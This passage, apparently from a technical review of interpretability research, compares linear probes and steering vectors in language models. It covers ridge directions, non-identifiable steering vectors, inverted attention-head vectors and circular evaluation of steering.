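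The conversion doesn't remove sampling noise. When the estimated covariance S is invertible, the same algebra turns the estimated discriminant into the estimated mean difference δ̂, with all of its noise. A researcher who wants this pattern can compute the mean difference directly, without estimating a covariance.

Converting probes to patterns can also make unrelated probes look alike, because multiplying by Σₕ stretches every vector along the axes with the most variance. Suppose one axis has a variance of 1,000 and the other 4,095 each have a variance of 1. Two random probes would have a cosine near zero, but their patterns would usually have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9. Similar patterns are therefore weak evidence that two probes detect the same thing.

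Neuroscientists still use the conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic brain recordings but interprets only the sizes of the entries, because class labels, regularisation and correlated sources can affect their signs.

### Where probing and steering work best

Steering adds a vector to the activations, so it might work best along a pattern, whereas reading a concept requires a filter. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with ridge directions, which run from near the discriminant to the mean difference as the penalty λ grows.

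The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer a little under halfway through the model. The truthfulness data were the 817 questions of TruthfulQA with their 5,882 true and false answers, and the sentiment data were 2,000 Yelp reviews. Directions were computed from about half of each dataset at 13 values of λ, from a thousandth of the average variance to a thousand times it, with the mean difference added as an endpoint.

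Because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at a fixed side effect:

1. Steer with each direction at six strengths.
2. At each strength, measure how much the model's next-token predictions change on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
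3. Estimate the steering effect at the strength where this change reaches a fixed small value.

For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive words against negative ones.

In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best with λ near the average variance, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance, much closer to the mean difference. The best λ was larger for steering than for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

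On truthfulness, the direction at the average-variance penalty had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. Much of this follows from the angle between them. Its cosine with the mean difference was low, and the side-effect limit allowed it to push only slightly harder. If only the part of the push along the mean difference changes behaviour, then

relative effect ≈ (relative strength) × (cosine with the mean difference)

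For Llama, this predicts an effect of 38% at the average-variance penalty, but the measured effect was 21%. At ten times that penalty, the predicted and measured effects were both 74%. Across the family, the predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00.

The prediction was too low for Gemma, whose mean difference contains a large component that neither detects the concept nor steers the model. A few very large coordinates might be responsible, since Gemma-3 models have some of the largest activations ever measured, but Sadeghi and Becker didn't test this.

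For sentiment, the best probe at first steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. But the directions came from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". A control experiment used the same kind of text to find the directions and to test the steering. The table shows the steering effect at the average-variance penalty as a share of the mean difference's effect.

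| Concept | Model | Different texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

Matching the texts removed the advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment in Llama and Gemma, and reduced it from 56% to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, matching had the opposite effect. Removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect by two thirds, so the probe direction now steered better. Steering still peaked at a larger λ than probing in all six cases. That ordering is reliable, but the best steering direction depends on the texts, the layer and the steering method.

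Sampling error could also explain some of the probe directions' weakness. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than dimensions, so their small-λ directions contain errors from S as well as the deliberate tilt that cancels noise. Split-half cosines at each λ would help separate the two. The gap between probing and steering may be smaller for other concepts. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards admitting they didn't know an answer, the probe direction was weaker than the mean difference in Llama but about as effective in Qwen and Gemma.

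They also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The map from the source model to the target applies directly to a steering vector, which is a displacement, but a probe is a readout and needs the transpose of the map from the target back to the source. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC, while transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. These percentages measure different things, and nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by criteria set in advance. Still, a probe's transferring well is little evidence that the corresponding steering vector will.

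### Different vectors with the same effect

Steering is often taken as evidence that a vector represents a concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out one vector. For a small push of strength α, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

change in outputs ≈ α·J·v

where J is a matrix of the outputs' sensitivities to each activation coordinate. Suppose some vector v₀ has no effect, so that J·v₀ = 0. Then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, as does v plus any multiple of v₀. If v₀ has no effect on any prompt, testing more prompts won't reveal which vector is the right one.

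The argument is valid if such vectors exist, but the evidence that they fill most of activation space is weak. J has more rows than columns, so it may have no exact null directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts, and concluded that it makes up 94% of the dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B. But 200 activations vary along at most 199 axes, so at least 95% of the 4,096 dimensions would look empty regardless of the model. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary could also have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify that the null space they estimated matches the null space of J.

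In their main experiment, they computed steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, using 50 prompt pairs per trait. They then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each steering vector and used automatic classifiers to compare the texts produced with and without this addition on 100 prompts. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both below the 0.2 threshold under which they count a difference as negligible.

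The length of the original steering vectors is not reported, so the perturbation may have been small relative to them. If a steering vector has length 5, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by only about 11 degrees.

A larger perturbation wouldn't solve the problem, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction. If exactly one direction controlled formality, adding a random vector would barely change the push along that direction, so formality would stay about the same. The experiment would therefore give the same result whether many directions control the trait or only one.

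An additional test added perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector and measured the raw output scores. They changed the scores 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector had, so these vectors were clearly not in the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise instead that adding a perpendicular vector changed the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the steering vector with a random one. Because replacement removes one vector and adds another, the expected ratio would be 1/√2, or 0.71, even with no null space, if the outputs were equally sensitive to every direction. The five values for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73. The ratio is lower in Llama, where the steering vectors had more effect than random ones.

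Weak steering could also explain the similar classifier scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath give no effect size for steered text against unsteered text, and any two vectors that hardly change a trait will seem equivalent. The same doubt applies to their comparison of extraction methods, which tested the mean difference against a first principal component for each trait. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the resulting texts differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in substantially opposite directions but gave similar scores, and the simplest explanation is that neither changed sentiment much.

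Some of their results also conflict. In the experiment that included other kinds of prompts, the perturbation changed truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations even on the original kind. They attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance for these traits, but higher variance alone should not increase the measured change, which is already divided by the standard deviation.

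A successful steering experiment tests the whole vector, so it doesn't show which part of the vector was responsible. The mean difference δ can still be estimated, because the distribution of activations and labels determines it uniquely. With enough data, the estimate δ̂ converges to δ, even if part of δ has no effect on behaviour.

### Directions that detect a concept but suppress it

A vector can detect a concept accurately and still steer the model in the wrong direction. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found such cases in the outputs of individual attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel within a layer. They computed a mean-difference vector for each head, kept the vectors that detected the concept well, and steered with each one separately at more than 40 strengths.

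One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding more of it made the model favour the wealth-seeking answer less. Sampling noise can't plausibly explain this, because a vector that separates the classes so well almost certainly has the right sign as a detector. More data would make the vector more precise, but adding it would still steer the model in the wrong direction.

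The researchers searched for the three strongest inverted vectors in each of 15 combinations of model and concept, 45 in all. They chose these vectors using validation questions and confirmed the pattern on test questions. Because they looked for extreme cases, the total of 45 doesn't show how common inversion is.

A calculation shows how inversion could arise. Suppose two coordinates both increase with the strength c of a concept, with x₁ = 2c and x₂ = c, and a later layer estimates the concept as x₁ − x₂. Each coordinate detects the concept perfectly, but increasing x₂ alone lowers the model's estimate, because the model's filter gives x₂ a negative weight even though its pattern is positive. Torop and colleagues don't establish what causes inversion in real models, but they found that inverted vectors usually push later heads towards the activations they have when the concept is absent.

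This let them predict the sign without generating text. They steered one head at a time, measured the average response of later heads that detect the concept, and reversed the vector if the response was negative. The rule correctly classified 82% of the 90 selected vectors, half of which were inverted and half normal. Applying it to a method that steers many heads at once improved 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. All three exceptions were in Qwen.

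### Circular tests of steering

Researchers sometimes check whether steering worked by projecting the activations of the generated text onto the concept vector used for steering. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, warns that a higher projection doesn't establish that the text is more about the concept. Anything the vector contains can raise the projection, including features that merely accompanied the concept in the texts used to compute the vector.

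Gangloff computed vectors for mathematical concepts, such as groups and rings, by averaging activations on texts about each concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. He steered two reasoning models by adding these vectors, then passed the finished texts through the models again without the vectors.

For comparison, Gangloff inserted one real sentence about a concept into unsteered text. This raised the projection by 0.15 standard deviations, and another language model, used as a judge, detected the difference. Steering raised the projection by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge detected essentially no change in how much the text was about the concept. The projection alone would have made steering look more effective than adding real content.

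Evaluating a steering vector requires a measure that doesn't depend on the vector. If a truthfulness vector partly encodes length, steering might produce longer texts, which would score higher on the vector even if they were no more truthful. Holding out data doesn't fix this, because the new texts would still be scored on the same vector.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) uses such a measure for features from sparse autoencoders. A language model judge receives three unlabeled answers to the same prompt in shuffled order: one without steering, one steered with the feature, and one steered with a random direction of the same length. It rates each answer from 0 to 4 on how strongly it expresses the target concept. This avoids circularity, but random directions are an easy control to beat, as the earlier comparison of control vectors showed.

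A vector can improve the score on an independent measure without making the intended change. If a model wrongly answers "no" to a set of questions, a vector that makes it answer "yes" to everything will appear to repair its reasoning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends also testing related questions that the model already answers correctly. If accuracy on those falls sharply, the vector has added a bias towards one answer. For models with public weights, the paper also recommends reporting the vector's cosine with the directions that raise the scores of the answer labels.

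### Use and representation

One view is that a direction needs no justification beyond its use. A detector that works on new data is a good detector, whether or not the model uses the same direction, and a vector that reliably changes behaviour is a good steering vector. An advantage of this view is that researchers can test either use directly, but each test supports only the use it examined. A high AUROC doesn't justify steering with the same vector, as the inverted heads show, and it doesn't guarantee the same AUROC on a different kind of text.

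The other view is that a direction should correspond to something the model computes. The main practical argument is that knowing why a direction works would help predict when it will fail. For example, a truthfulness probe that actually detects how often a claim appears in the training data might pass every available test and then fail on popular misconceptions. Someone who understood what the probe detects could predict this failure without testing it on misconceptions.

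This standard is harder to meet, and it can be too strict if it requires a single direction per concept. A model may write a concept into the residual stream along one direction and read it with weights that point along another, just as a pattern differs from its filter. Both directions would then be part of the computation. Gangloff compared mean-difference vectors with the directions that most raise the probability of writing a concept's name. At the layer used for steering, the cosines between them averaged 0.06 and 0.09 for emotions in the two models, and had medians of 0.02 and 0.01 for mathematical concepts. Such low cosines show that "the direction of the concept" is ambiguous, but not that either direction is wrong.

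A direction can be justified as a tool by its usefulness, provided it is tested in conditions like those in which people will rely on it. To claim that it represents a concept, researchers need evidence that the concept itself changes the activations along the direction, which requires controlling for confounds, and that later layers respond to that change. Steering with separate parts of a vector would give better evidence than steering with the whole, because it could show which parts matter. Measuring the response of later heads, as Torop and colleagues did, also helps connect a vector to the model's computation.

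Simple baselines also help in interpreting a direction. In Gangloff's experiments, concept vectors separated texts about a concept from other texts with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79, but word statistics reached 0.98. The separation therefore doesn't show that the vectors capture anything beyond vocabulary.

The same experiments show why a vector's failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. The vectors did not identify which mathematical objects belonged to a given structure, such as whether the integers form an abelian group. Yet the models represented this distinction, since a linear probe trained on statements about other structures separated true statements from close but false ones, with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one. A mean difference also captured the distinction when Gangloff computed it from questions such as "Is x a c?", using the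 activations at the object's name. Its AUROC on these questions was 0.82 to 0.89, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for the original vectors. The original vectors missed the distinction because of the texts, token position and baseline used to compute them, so a larger sample would not have corrected the failure.
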